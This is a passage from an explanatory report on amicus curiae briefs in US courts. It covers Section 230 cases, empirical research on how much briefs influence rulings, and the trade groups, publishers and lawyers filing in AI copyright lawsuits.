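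The amici did not get everything they wanted. The American Antitrust Institute reports in *U.S. Supreme Court Prevents Copyright Owners from Controlling Functional Elements of Software* that the majority cited and quoted its brief, but acknowledges that the Court did not decide whether copyright covers such functional code at all. A ruling that it does not would have protected anyone who copies an interface, but under the fair use ruling the next company must argue the four factors on its own facts.

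*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) is the fair use precedent that lawyers argue over most in AI cases. Google had scanned more than 20 million books, many still in copyright, so that people could search them and see short snippets. In an amicus brief, digital humanities scholars told the trial judge, Denny Chin, that the scans allowed new kinds of research, such as tracking when writers stopped treating "the United States" as a plural. Chin cited the brief in his ruling for Google. When the federal appeals court in New York upheld that ruling, Judge Pierre Leval repeated the example but cited Chin rather than the brief. Leval did not need an amicus to supply the legal rule, because he had proposed the modern test of transformative use in a 1990 article. He held that searching a book's text serves a very different purpose from reading it, and that the snippets were too short and scattered to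 replace the book. AI companies cite the decision because it allowed the copying of whole books for a new purpose. Authors reply that Google's search tool helped readers find books, whereas a language model can produce text that competes with them.

### One statute, with and without amici

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. It provides that no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplies. Under libel law, a newspaper that prints a libel in a letter to the editor can be liable as a publisher, while a bookshop that sells a libellous book is usually liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it. Section 230 plainly meant that an online service could not be treated like the newspaper, but the courts had to work out whether it could be treated like the bookshop.

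The Fourth Circuit was the first appeals court to rule on Section 230, in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts after he complained. The court held that making AOL liable after notice would treat it as a publisher, so Section 230 barred the claim. It reasoned that a service facing a lawsuit over every complaint would delete whatever anyone complained about. The published opinion names no amicus. The decision bound only the federal courts in one region, but courts across the country followed it, and for a quarter of a century it was the main reason that people harmed by a post could rarely sue the platform.

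The Supreme Court heard its first case on Section 230, *Gonzalez v. Google*, in February 2023. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student who died in the Islamic State (ISIS) attacks on Paris in 2015, had sued Google under an anti-terrorism law. According to the Knight Institute's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, the family claimed that YouTube had let ISIS post videos and that its algorithms had recommended them. The second claim was an attempt to get around *Zeran* by arguing that recommending a video was Google's own act, even if Google was not the video's publisher. The Ninth Circuit had ruled that Section 230 protected Google.

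Nearly every large platform recommends posts by algorithm, and its search results are hard to distinguish from recommendations. *Fate of Internet May Hang with Supreme Court Case* (2023) reported that nearly 80 amicus briefs were filed in a Supreme Court case involving Google. The article appeared on Project DISCO, a blog of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Google. Project DISCO counted more than 20 companies, 14 industry bodies, 40 civil society organizations, 28 states, 20 current and former members of Congress, and the US government.

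The defence of Section 230 was well organized. CCIA (2023) filed a joint brief with five other trade groups, among them NetChoice, which represents online businesses. NetChoice then published a guide for reporters, *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). Its table of contents makes the coalition look very broad, listing the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, authors, internet creators and technology companies. Some of the briefs were themselves filed by coalitions. In Chamber of Progress' *Amicus brief*, the trade group and six other organizations, including LGBT and multicultural media groups, argued that platforms have a First Amendment right to decide what to show and that algorithms help to protect marginalized users.

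Others wanted the Court to narrow the immunity or took no side. CertPool, a site that reproduces court dockets, lists briefs from Senator Josh Hawley, the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and Common Sense Media, which filed with the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen. Just Security's *Mapping the Key Arguments in Supreme Court Amicus Briefs in Gonzalez* calls a full assessment of each brief "unwieldy" and covers only the most common arguments. The justices and their clerks had about a month between the last briefs and the hearing, and they had other cases to prepare for. The seventieth brief probably added little to the first ten, as Posner would have predicted.

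The justices may have taken the number of filers as a message in itself. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan doubted that the Court should be the one to rework the law, and remarked that its members were not "the nine greatest experts on the internet". Justice Brett Kavanaugh raised warnings that a narrower reading could crash the digital economy, and suggested that Congress was better placed to judge such predictions. The industry had raised the same concerns in its briefs.

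On May 18 the Court declined to decide the question because the family's claims would probably fail under its ruling that day in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, whatever Section 230 meant. In *Taamneh*, the justices unanimously held that platforms had not aided an ISIS attack merely by hosting the group's posts and recommending them in the ordinary way. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* records that the Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's decision and told it to reconsider the case. Law360's *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al., Petitioners v. Google LLC* lists a headline about "Big Tech" breathing a sigh of relief.

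*Taamneh* is enough to explain this caution, without crediting the 80 briefs. Courts usually avoid a hard question when an easier one disposes of the case, even when no amici have filed. The briefs may have made avoidance more attractive by persuading some justices that a mistake would have serious consequences, but the unsigned opinion is only three pages long and doesn't show whether they did. Either way, the result suited the platforms, since *Zeran* remained in force in the lower courts and anyone who wanted a narrower Section 230 still had to persuade Congress or bring another case. The justices considered the platforms' own speech rights a year later, in *Moody v. NetChoice*.

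The number of briefs in these cases reflects how much people already had at stake more than how much the briefs achieved. Hollaar, a professor who wrote his own brief, has a stronger claim to have shaped a rule than any trade group in *Gonzalez*, because he offered the Court an answer when it needed one. The best time to shape Section 230 was probably 1997, when nobody had yet settled what it meant. Several of the groups that filed in 2023, including the Cato Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union, already existed and could have taken part then. But Google was not founded until 1998 and YouTube until 2005, and the people whom later posts would harm had no reason to follow a case about T-shirt advertisements.

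## What studies find about the influence of amicus briefs

Political scientists have tried for more than fifty years to measure the effects of amicus briefs, almost always at the US Supreme Court. There is fairly good evidence that briefs help get a case heard. It is much less clear whether they help a side win, and the federal government, rather than trade groups, has had the best results. Very little of this research covers trial judges, who have made most of the AI rulings.

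### Why a higher win rate is not an effect

*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000) describes an early count by Steven Puro, who found that amici backed the winning side in 55% of their filings between 1920 and 1966. Puro attributed this not to the briefs but to the Court favouring liberal positions in those years, when groups with liberal aims filed more often. He also suspected that groups file partly to look good to their members, which gives them a reason to pick likely winners.

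Suppose a trade group can file in any of 200 cases and its briefs have no effect on the outcomes. In 100 of the cases its side has a strong argument and wins 70% of the time. In the other 100 the argument is weak and its side wins 40% of the time. If the group prefers cases its side is likely to win, it might file in 80 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones. Its side then wins 64 of the 100 cases with a brief and 46 of the 100 without, an 18-point gap due entirely to which cases the group chose.

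Suppose each brief adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning, but the group files where it most fears losing, in 80 weak cases and 20 strong ones. Its side wins 56 of the cases with a brief and 64 of those without, so the briefs appear to lower its chances.

Nobody has a reliable measure of how strong a case was before the judges decided it. With one, a researcher could avoid both mistakes by comparing cases of similar strength. In the first example, that comparison would show the group's side winning 70% of strong cases both with and without a brief. Statistical controls don't solve the problem, because they adjust only for what the researcher has recorded, such as the subject of the case or the politics of the justices. Assigning briefs to cases at random would solve it, but none of the researchers below could do that.

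### Getting the Court to take a case

Caldeira and Wright (1988), in *Organized Interests and Agenda Setting in the Supreme Court*, examined 1,906 petitions from the Supreme Court's 1982 term, of which the Court granted 145, or 7.6%. It granted 36% of the 148 petitions on which amici had filed, and 5% of the rest. The difference remained when Caldeira and Wright controlled for the other influences scholars had identified, such as a conflict between lower courts.

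Briefs opposing review also made it more likely, though by less. Caldeira and Wright infer that a brief at this stage mainly signals that the case matters to outsiders, regardless of its arguments. A trade group that is happy with a lower court's ruling might therefore do better not to file a brief when the losing side petitions for review.

Selection could still explain part of this. Groups spend money on petitions that look important, and the justices look for important cases too, so both may be reacting to something that the controls miss. Zuber, Sommer and Parent studied how groups decide whether to file at the petition stage in *Setting the Agenda of the United States Supreme Court* and found that several factors influence the choice. Still, selection alone seems unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The textbook chapter *Court Procedures* confirms the link with newer data, and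 it is plausible that briefs influence which cases the justices take, since they have thousands of petitions to sort.

### Winning the case

In 1993, Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan tried to deal with selection by matching cases. They paired cases in which interest groups had filed for only one side with cases in which neither side had amicus support. Both cases in a pair came from the same term, involved the same kinds of parties and fell into the same one of 13 subject categories. They found 132 pairs in ten terms between 1967 and 1987. Parties with amicus support won almost exactly as often as parties without it, and having two or three supporters made no difference.

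This result is weaker than it looks. Kearney and Merrill point out that the categories were so crude that any two disputes between a union and an employer counted as the same issue. The matching also did not account for the strength of the arguments. The sample was small too. With 132 cases in each group, chance alone can easily change the difference between the win rates by 12 percentage points in either direction, so Songer and Sheehan could have missed a real effect of five points.

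Kearney and Merrill collected far more data, on all 6,141 cases the Court heard in its 1946 to 1995 terms. Amici filed in 23% of cases in the first decade and 85% in the last. In cases without any amicus brief, the petitioner (the side that lost in the lower court and asked for review) won 60% of the time, probably because the justices tend to take cases they think the lower court got wrong. Petitioners won at nearly the same rate when amici supported them. When amici supported the respondent, the side that won below, petitioners won just under 53% of the time.

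Kearney and Merrill then looked at cases in which only one side had amicus support. They repeated the comparison without cases involving the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court and wins unusually often. The table shows the supported side's gain in percentage points, compared with cases with no amicus briefs. For respondents, the gain is the fall in the petitioner's win rate.

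| Briefs, with none for the other side | All cases | Cases without the Solicitor General |
|---|---|---|
| One for the petitioner | 7 | 7 |
| Two for the petitioner | 11 | 19 |
| Three or more for the petitioner | −1 | 9 |
| One for the respondent | 4 | 15 |
| Two for the respondent | 10 | 24 |
| Three or more for the respondent | 4 | 0 |

The first two briefs seem to help, but with more than two the advantage shrinks or disappears. Kearney and Merrill cautiously conclude that briefs work by supplying law or facts that a party's own lawyers left out. On this view, respondents gain more because their lawyers tend to have less Supreme Court experience. A petitioner's lawyer has already persuaded the Court to take the case, which it does for only about 4% of petitions. Kearney and Merrill suggest that further briefs add so little because cases with many briefs are often controversial, and the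 justices' own politics matter more in those cases. They find it less plausible that two briefs usually supply all the useful information and that additional ones annoy the Court.

Kearney and Merrill also counted the briefs of four frequent filers separately: the Solicitor General, the states, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. But when they did, having more of the remaining briefs than the other side no longer had a statistically significant link to winning. There may have been too few cases left to show a link, or the frequent filers may have produced the original effect. Either way, the study is weak evidence that an ordinary trade group's brief changes who wins.

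The opposing sides also tend to attract similar numbers of briefs. Kearney and Merrill compare this to an arms race, in which groups file because they fear their rivals will. The dissertation *Friendly Fire* found the same pattern in the 2007 to 2011 terms. This makes influence harder to detect, since effective briefs on opposite sides may cancel out and leave win rates unchanged.

*Curating Amicus Coalitions*, which covers the 2022 to 2024 terms, finds that the side with more briefs wins more often, but only in cases that attract many briefs overall. Kearney and Merrill had earlier found an advantage only in cases with few briefs. This is a guess, but the big cases of recent terms may have drawn more briefs on the side that the Court's conservative majority already preferred. A correlation over three terms cannot rule that out.

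### More briefs or better-known signers

A coalition can file many separate briefs or put many names on one. In the 1989 abortion case *Webster v. Reproductive Health Services*, 335 organizations on the abortion-rights side shared 31 briefs, while 85 on the other side produced 47. Collins (2004), a political scientist, used the difference between briefs and signatures to study why amicus support might work. The number of signers should matter if the justices care how many groups a ruling affects, but the number of briefs should matter more if they care about arguments and facts, because extra signatures add no information. Collins found that amicus support did improve a side's chances and that information was the better explanation. The number of briefs is only a rough measure of information, though, since ten briefs can make the same argument.

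Later studies by Collins linked amicus briefs to how liberal or conservative the Court's decisions were, and to the votes of individual justices. In *Quality Over Quantity*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) also considered who signed the briefs. They built a network linking organizations that had signed the same brief, and scored each one by eigenvector centrality, which makes a group's score proportional to the sum of the scores of the groups it is linked to. Signing with a few well-connected partners can therefore raise a group's score more than signing with many poorly connected ones. They then compared the highest score among the signers on each side of a case with the justices' votes from 1946 to 2001.

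When the liberal side had at least three more briefs than the conservative side, the signers' connections made no detectable difference. In the remaining cases, which were much more common, connections had a small effect. A large increase of two standard deviations in the top conservative signer's connection score lowered the probability of a liberal vote by about three percentage points. The same increase for the top liberal signer raised it by about one point.

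The liberal figure is small partly because it averages two opposite reactions. A fairly liberal justice's probability of voting for the liberal side rose from 74% with the least-connected liberal signer to 83% with the best-connected one, while a fairly conservative justice's fell from 46% to 39%. If briefs influenced justices only by supplying good arguments, a better-connected signer should not drive votes away. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues think that conservative justices may take a prominent liberal group's name as a sign of which side to oppose. But the same split could arise if prominent liberal groups file mostly in politically charged cases, where the justices would divide along these lines anyway.

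The score is also a doubtful measure of prestige. The perfume makers Chanel, Caron and Charles of the Ritz were among the five top groups of the 1950s, with identical scores, probably because they had signed the same large brief. The justices are unlikely to have given their views special weight. But other evidence supports the idea that names matter. Supreme Court clerks, who are often the first to read the briefs, told another researcher that they look more carefully at those from certain organizations, including the ACLU and the US Chamber of Commerce.

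### Words that reach the opinion

*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content* (Collins, Corley and Hamner, 2015) measures influence by shared wording rather than by who won, because a brief can shape the rule even if the side it supports loses, and that side can win without the brief contributing anything. The study used plagiarism-detection software to compare 2,016 amicus briefs with 229 majority opinions from the 2002 to 2004 terms, looking for matching phrases of at least six words and allowing for small edits.

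On average, 2.7% of an opinion matched any one amicus brief. Earlier studies using the same method found 9.8% for the parties' briefs and 4.3% for lower court opinions. About a fifth of the amicus briefs had no match. In a sample of 60 briefs with matches, the justices used only seven of the 1,032 shared phrases to criticize a brief.

The filer's identity mattered here too. Other things being equal, opinions shared 135% more language with the Solicitor General's briefs than with other amicus briefs. The increase was 24% for nine private organizations whose briefs clerks had named as worth reading carefully, and 13% for states. Opinions also shared more language with clearly written briefs. The overlap was smaller in cases that seemed to interest the justices more, judging by how much they spoke at the hearing. This suggests that amici influence the wording of opinions less in the cases that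 attract the most attention.

Collins and colleagues found that the more an amicus brief repeated the party it supported, the more of its language appeared in the opinion, which seems to contradict the Supreme Court's own advice against repetition. They suggest that repetition makes an argument seem more valid. But if a justice copies a sentence that appears in both a party's brief and an amicus brief, the software counts it as a match with both, even if the justice never opened the amicus brief. *The Influence of Unique Information in Briefs on Supreme Court Opinion Content* (2019), which covers more than 12,000 briefs, also found that opinions were more likely to adopt information that several briefs shared. That finding is ambiguous too, because many briefs will mention the most important facts and precedents anyway.

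Text comparison avoids part of the selection problem, since backing likely winners does not by itself put a group's sentences into an opinion. It still cannot show what the justice would have written without the brief, and it misses ideas the justice reworded. Hollaar's brief in *Grokster* resembled the Court's reasoning more than its phrasing, so text-comparison software could easily overlook it. Citations are not a good substitute, because Kearney and Merrill found that the justices mentioned at least one amicus in 28% of the cases that had any, but that the briefs they cited were no more likely than others to be on the winning side.

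### Facts that nobody has tested

In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts* (2014), Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor at William & Mary, criticizes Supreme Court justices for citing amicus briefs to support general claims about the world, such as how a medical procedure works or how an industry behaves. Some of these claims rest on research that the amicus paid for, or on material that nobody else can check. No witness has sworn to them, and lower courts may treat them as established once they appear in a Supreme Court opinion.

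Much of what justices and clerks look for in a brief is factual. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues describe a survey of 70 former clerks, most of whom paid closer attention to briefs with social science data. They also cite a study of *Webster*, in which the justices' opinions cited amicus briefs 29 times. Eighteen of those citations concerned medical arguments, nine concerned religious sources and two concerned law. Justices may be turning to briefs for facts more often. TaxProf Blog's *The Rise of Law Profs’ Amicus Briefs* (2026) excerpts an analysis by Adam Feldman, who finds that justices increasingly use scholars' briefs for empirical and historical claims as well as for legal analysis.

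Defenders of amicus briefs can argue that judges must get such facts somewhere. A justice who searches the internet alone may find worse ones, and the parties will not know until the opinion comes out, whereas the other side can answer a brief. This argument is strongest when both sides have amici and time to respond. But the Supreme Court does not accept reply briefs from amici, so the respondent's supporters usually file last and only the petitioner can answer them.

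Support can also be lopsided. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), 14 briefs, most from organizations of therapists and social workers, urged the Court to protect the confidentiality of psychotherapy, and nobody filed on the other side. The Court agreed with the therapists. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in dissent that no self-interested organization exists to pursue "truth in the federal courts". Larsen's criticism is strongest in cases like this one, where no organized group has a reason to check the claims. A trial judge can address the problem better than a justice can, by insisting on hearing a witness.

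### Briefs that lawyers recruit

*The Amicus Machine* (2016), by Larsen and Neal Devins, examines how the briefs come about, using a survey of lawyers who regularly argue before the Supreme Court. According to *Retooling the Amicus Machine*, a published response, they found that parties and their lawyers regularly ask outsiders to file. Many briefs therefore come from an organized campaign rather than from groups that happened to notice the case.

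This kind of organization may help explain the growth in the number of amicus briefs. According to The New York Times, amici filed six briefs in the school segregation case *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), 23 in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and 147 in the same-sex marriage case of 2015.

Recruitment makes the number of briefs a less reliable measure of public concern. If one party's lawyer has spent a month telephoning possible amici and the other's has not, the count reflects the lawyers' efforts more than it reflects who the ruling will affect. Recruitment also makes a group's decision to file depend partly on a lawyer's judgment of the case, which researchers cannot observe.

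Larsen and Devins nevertheless think the system does more good than harm. It gives the justices useful information and gives other parties a counterweight to the federal government's expert lawyers. Recruitment can also reduce repetition, since a lawyer who coordinates ten briefs can ask an engineer to explain the technology and a small business to explain its costs, so that they do not all repeat the party's argument. The abortion-rights side made some effort to do this in *Webster*.

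This defence is convincing on the quality of the briefs but less so on fairness, because a party that cannot afford a specialist will probably get less of this help. The specialists also concentrate on the Supreme Court, so the survey provides little evidence about how amici come to file in a district court.

### Appeals courts and trial courts

*Amici curiae in the U.S. Courts of Appeals* says that scholars know "little to nothing" about amici in those courts. A later dissertation by Black (2018) found that groups choose their cases strategically there too, and that the amount of information they give judges matters more than the type of group. Collins and a co-author found that conservative judges on lower courts responded to the number of briefs on either side, while liberal judges did not.

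The strongest results come from state supreme courts. Songer and Ashlyn Kuersten studied the supreme courts of Georgia, North Carolina and South Carolina between 1983 and 1990, using win rates, matched pairs and regression. Amicus support was associated with a better chance of winning under all three methods, by as much as 30% in some comparisons. Songer and Kuersten did not say why their result differed so much from the matched-pair study of the US Supreme Court. One possible reason is that parties in state courts more often have lawyers who leave gaps for an amicus to fill.

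Simard surveyed federal judges for *An Empirical Study of Amici Curiae in Federal Court*. Appellate judges were more likely to value an amicus's arguments when they saw the amicus as prestigious, which fits the findings on Supreme Court clerks. Simard also notes that amici frequently raise arguments missing from the parties' briefs. A survey shows only what judges believe, or are willing to admit, about their own reading, but there is very little other evidence on trial judges.

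Some of the Supreme Court findings do not apply to trial courts. Caldeira and Wright's result has no direct use there because district judges cannot choose which cases to hear. It may matter later, when a court of appeals decides whether to accept an interlocutory appeal, because that court also has to judge whether a question is worth its time. The findings on ideology and famous signers also fit trial courts poorly because they come from justices, who can overturn precedent that district judges have to follow.

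Kearney and Merrill's explanation is a better candidate. If briefs help by supplying what a party's lawyers left out, they should help in any court, and most when one side has weak lawyers. An amicus would then have less to add to a copyright suit between an AI company and a large publisher, both with expensive lawyers, than to a suit brought by someone with one overworked lawyer. Most district court cases that attract amici probably have only a few briefs, and Kearney and Merrill found the largest gains in cases with few briefs.

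Influence is easier to trace when there are only two or three briefs, because a reader can compare them with the parties' arguments, the hearing transcript and the ruling to see where an idea first appeared. But the selection problem is worse in district court, where a judge can refuse a brief. Judges who admit only the briefs that look useful have already selected the ones they are likely to agree with or cite.

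## The organizations that file in AI cases

The same organizations keep filing in the AI copyright cases, and none has switched sides in the cases below. Technology trade groups, library associations and several civil liberties groups back the AI companies. Publishers', authors' and music groups back the copyright owners. Many of these filers also lobby or sue over the same issues, or hire lawyers who represent AI companies in other cases.

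Six of the seven cases in the table concern copyright. In *Ross*, the legal publisher Thomson Reuters sued a start-up that had copied its summaries of court rulings. Authors sued Meta in *Kadrey*, Anthropic in *Bartz* and the model developer Mosaic in *Mosaic*. Music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics in *Concord*. *OpenAI* combines more than a dozen suits by authors and news organizations. In the seventh case, *Garcia*, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her teenage son died by suicide.

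*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists many of the filers in *OpenAI*. *Anthropic supported by amici briefs in 9th Circuit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) lists the groups that backed Anthropic's attempt to appeal early in *Bartz*. The table draws on both articles, the briefs, and the groups' own announcements. It covers the most frequent filers and is not a complete list for any case.

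| Organization | Side | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | AI developer | Bartz, Concord, Mosaic, OpenAI |
| NetChoice | AI developer | Bartz, Concord, Mosaic, OpenAI |
| AI Progress | AI developer | Bartz, Concord, Mosaic |
| Chamber of Progress | AI developer | Concord, Mosaic, OpenAI |
| TechNet | AI developer | Bartz, OpenAI |
| Engine | AI developer | Bartz, OpenAI |
| Consumer Technology Association | AI developer | Bartz, OpenAI |
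| Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) | AI developer | Ross, Bartz, Mosaic, OpenAI |
| American Library Association and Association of Research Libraries | AI developer | Ross, Bartz, OpenAI |
| Public Knowledge | AI developer | Ross, Bartz, OpenAI |
| Authors Alliance | AI developer | Bartz, OpenAI |
| Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) | AI developer | Garcia |
| Association of American Publishers (AAP) | Copyright owner | Kadrey, Concord, Mosaic, OpenAI |
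| News/Media Alliance | Copyright owner | Concord, Mosaic, OpenAI |
| STM (academic publishers) | Copyright owner | Concord, Mosaic, OpenAI |
| Copyright Alliance | Copyright owner | Kadrey, OpenAI |
| Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) | Copyright owner | Concord, OpenAI |
| Authors Guild | Copyright owner | Concord; plaintiff in OpenAI |

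### The technology companies' trade groups

CCIA is more than 50 years old, and its members employ more than 1.6 million people, according to *CCIA Files Joint Amicus Brief in AI Training Lawsuit* (Jones, 2026). NetChoice shares some of CCIA's largest members, including Google, Amazon and Meta. It also regularly sues states over their social media laws, as it did in *Moody*. TechNet represents technology companies of many sizes, and Engine speaks for start-ups. The Consumer Technology Association filed in *Grokster* under its old name, the Consumer Electronics Association.

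AI Progress is newer, and its name doesn't indicate who funds it. In comments to the White House science office in March 2025, AI Progress (2025) listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least six of the eight have been defendants in copyright suits over AI. AI Progress was probably supporting a member when it filed for Anthropic in *Bartz* and *Concord*, though its membership may have changed since those comments. It is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can lobby freely and does not have to name its donors publicly. The file name of its comments includes "Avoq", the name of a Washington public affairs firm, which suggests that the firm helped prepare or submit them.

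In those comments, AI Progress also asked for things that a court hearing a fair use case could not grant. It wanted the government to reject any compulsory licence for training data, similar to the one Congress created for piano rolls in 1909. It argued that nobody could administer royalties on billions of works, many of them anonymous or unclaimed. It also wanted to stop governments from forcing developers to disclose what is in their datasets. A win on fair use would remove most of the pressure for a licence, so the group's briefs and lobbying have the same goal.

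Chamber of Progress calls itself a centre-left coalition. *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) names Amazon, Apple, Google, Midjourney, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its corporate partners. The group took in $29.9 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023. It also works on state laws, and Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) quotes its head of state relations warning lawmakers against driving innovation away.

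In October 2025 Chamber of Progress asked President Trump to order the Justice and Commerce Departments to support AI companies in the copyright suits. It wanted them to oppose large classes of plaintiffs and heavy damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). On September 4, 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in *OpenAI* urging the court to find training fair use (Albanese, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, 2026). The filing came about ten months after the request, and the administration had its own reasons to help American AI companies, so the timing is weak evidence that the group influenced it. But the request shows that a trade group may try to recruit the government as well as file its own brief.

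Google, Amazon and Midjourney appear on the member lists of both AI Progress and Chamber of Progress. A judge who counts trade groups will therefore overestimate how many separate companies support a position.

### Publishers, authors and music companies

The rights holders' groups can easily explain their interest because AI companies copied works that their members own. In AAP, N/MA and STM's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), filed in *Mosaic*, AAP describes itself as representing about 120 book, journal and education publishers. The News/Media Alliance represents more than 2,000 publishers, which account for nearly 90% of daily newspaper circulation in the United States. STM's members publish over 60% of journal articles in English.

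RIAA represents record companies, and NMPA represents music publishers like the plaintiffs in *Concord*. The two groups filed in that case in August 2024 with seven other organizations and again in 2026 with six, each time through the law firm Pryor Cashman (2026). The Copyright Alliance is an umbrella body whose members include AAP and RIAA. Like its opponents, it lobbies as well as files in court, and it has a campaign of briefings, events and social media to persuade policymakers that licensing is good for AI.

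The Authors Guild has acted as both party and amicus. It sued OpenAI in September 2023 and is still a named plaintiff, and in March 2026 it joined the publishers' brief in *Concord*. Its lawyers could cite a favourable ruling in *Concord* in the OpenAI case. Authors Alliance also speaks for writers but takes the other side, so neither group can speak for authors as a whole. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) presents the Alliance's argument that authors need fair use because they build on earlier work.

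Companies sometimes file without a trade group, even to help a competitor. LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025) reports 12 briefs supporting Thomson Reuters in *Ross*, and Legal Tech Monitor's *No One Can Own the Law* (2025) describes ten supporting Ross. One of the 12 came from RELX, which owns LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters's main rival in legal research. Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case* reports that RELX defended copyright in summaries of court rulings, which LexisNexis also sells.

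### Shared lawyers and reused text

The clearest evidence of coordination is a pair of briefs by CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice. They filed the first, *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), in *Concord* on April 27 and the second in *Mosaic* on August 27. The same two lawyers at Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati, Eric Tuttle and Paul Harold, signed both. The three main headings are identical, and most of the text under them is the same or nearly the same. All 24 court rulings that the second brief cites were among the 25 cited in the first.

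Some of the edits adapt the argument to a new plaintiff. In April the groups mocked the idea that AI models "trained on song lyrics will somehow replace songwriters", and in August they changed this to the idea that models trained on books "will somehow replace human writers". Other edits adapt it to the new defendant. The groups replaced an example about journalists analysing documents with one about lawyers and doctors reviewing long files, "a capability Mosaic itself pioneered". They also dropped five web pages published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from the August list of sources.

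A few changes are more legally substantive. The April brief described earlier rulings that allowed copying to build new tools. The August version added that fair use can apply even when people use those tools to make works that compete with the copyright owner's. This put more emphasis on whether competition from AI output counts as harm, which had become the main dispute.

Reusing a brief is not improper. The same legal question came before two judges, and rewriting a sound argument would waste money. But a brief that needs so few changes gives the second judge little information about the second case. It also costs less to produce, so the number of cases a group files in doesn't reliably show how much it cares about each one.

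The Copyright Alliance also reuses material, though the overlap is easier to see in its outline than in its wording. In *Kadrey*, the Copyright Alliance (2025) addressed Meta's preferred precedents: image search, *Google v. Oracle*, and reverse engineering, which means copying software to work out how it runs. In *OpenAI*, the Copyright Alliance (2026) covered the same precedents in the same order, explaining why each differed from AI training.

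The book and journal publishers have kept a stable core and changed the partners around it. AAP and STM signed joint briefs in all three of the big 2026 cases:

- In *Concord*, the News/Media Alliance and the Authors Guild joined them.
- In *Mosaic*, only the News/Media Alliance did.
- In *OpenAI*, their partners were the Independent Book Publishers Association and CCC, which sells copyright licences on behalf of publishers.

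The Authors Guild could not file as an amicus in *OpenAI* because it was a party. The News/Media Alliance may have wanted a separate brief there because news organizations had brought their own claims, but that is a guess. It made sense to add CCC to a brief arguing that licences are practical to buy, although CCC would profit directly if the court agreed.

In both the *Concord* and *Mosaic* briefs, the publishers argue that training is not transformative and that it harms a real market for licences. In *Concord* they put more emphasis on memorization, a model's ability to reproduce text it was trained on. STM's *Book, news, and journal publishers join with authors in amicus brief* (2026) describes how they relied on research from Stanford and Yale for this point. AAP's deputy general counsel and an outside firm signed the *Mosaic* brief for all three organizations.

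In a footnote to their *Mosaic* motion, the publishers stated that no party or party's lawyer wrote or paid for the brief. They made the statement under the appeals courts' disclosure rule and the procedures for amicus briefs that the judge, Charles Breyer, had set in June. They left out which members paid, as the appellate rule allows. To persuade Breyer to accept the brief, they cited Samuel Alito's defence of amicus briefs in *Neonatology* and a ruling from one of NetChoice's lawsuits.

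Hendrix's links show several joint filings in *OpenAI*, because organizations that signed the same brief share a docket number. CCIA, NetChoice and TechNet filed together. The two library associations filed with the Consumer Technology Association, whose electronics companies have little in common with libraries except an interest in broad fair use. The News/Media Alliance filed with the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and Chamber of Progress filed with the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr., whose profession AI music might threaten.

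Lawyers also connect the trade groups to defendants in other cases. Dayen reports that in October 2025 Tuttle was representing Google in an AI copyright suit over six of its products. He had also helped write a 2024 brief supporting Anthropic in the song lyrics case, which Chamber of Progress and NetChoice led. (Dayen writes that Anthropic "ultimately lost" that case, but the parties were still seeking summary judgment in 2026.) Another lawyer, Sy Damle, wrote a letter for a coalition that wanted little new copyright regulation of AI, and Chamber of Progress signed it. Damle represented Anthropic and was among the defence lawyers in a case involving Midjourney.

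None of this breaks the disclosure rules, because Google was not a party to *Concord* or *Mosaic*. But a lawyer who defends one AI company and writes an amicus brief for another has a good reason to keep the arguments consistent, and a judge who sees only one case may not know about the connection.

### Nonprofits on the technology companies' side

EFF, a digital rights group, says more than 30,000 members support it. Public Knowledge campaigns on internet and copyright policy. The two often sign briefs together. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) supported OpenAI and its co-defendants in an appeal over the coding assistant Copilot. The two library associations file jointly as the Library Copyright Alliance. In March 2026, the library associations signed a brief in *Emmerich v. Particle Media* with EFF, Public Knowledge and two trade groups,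 CCIA and Chamber of Progress.

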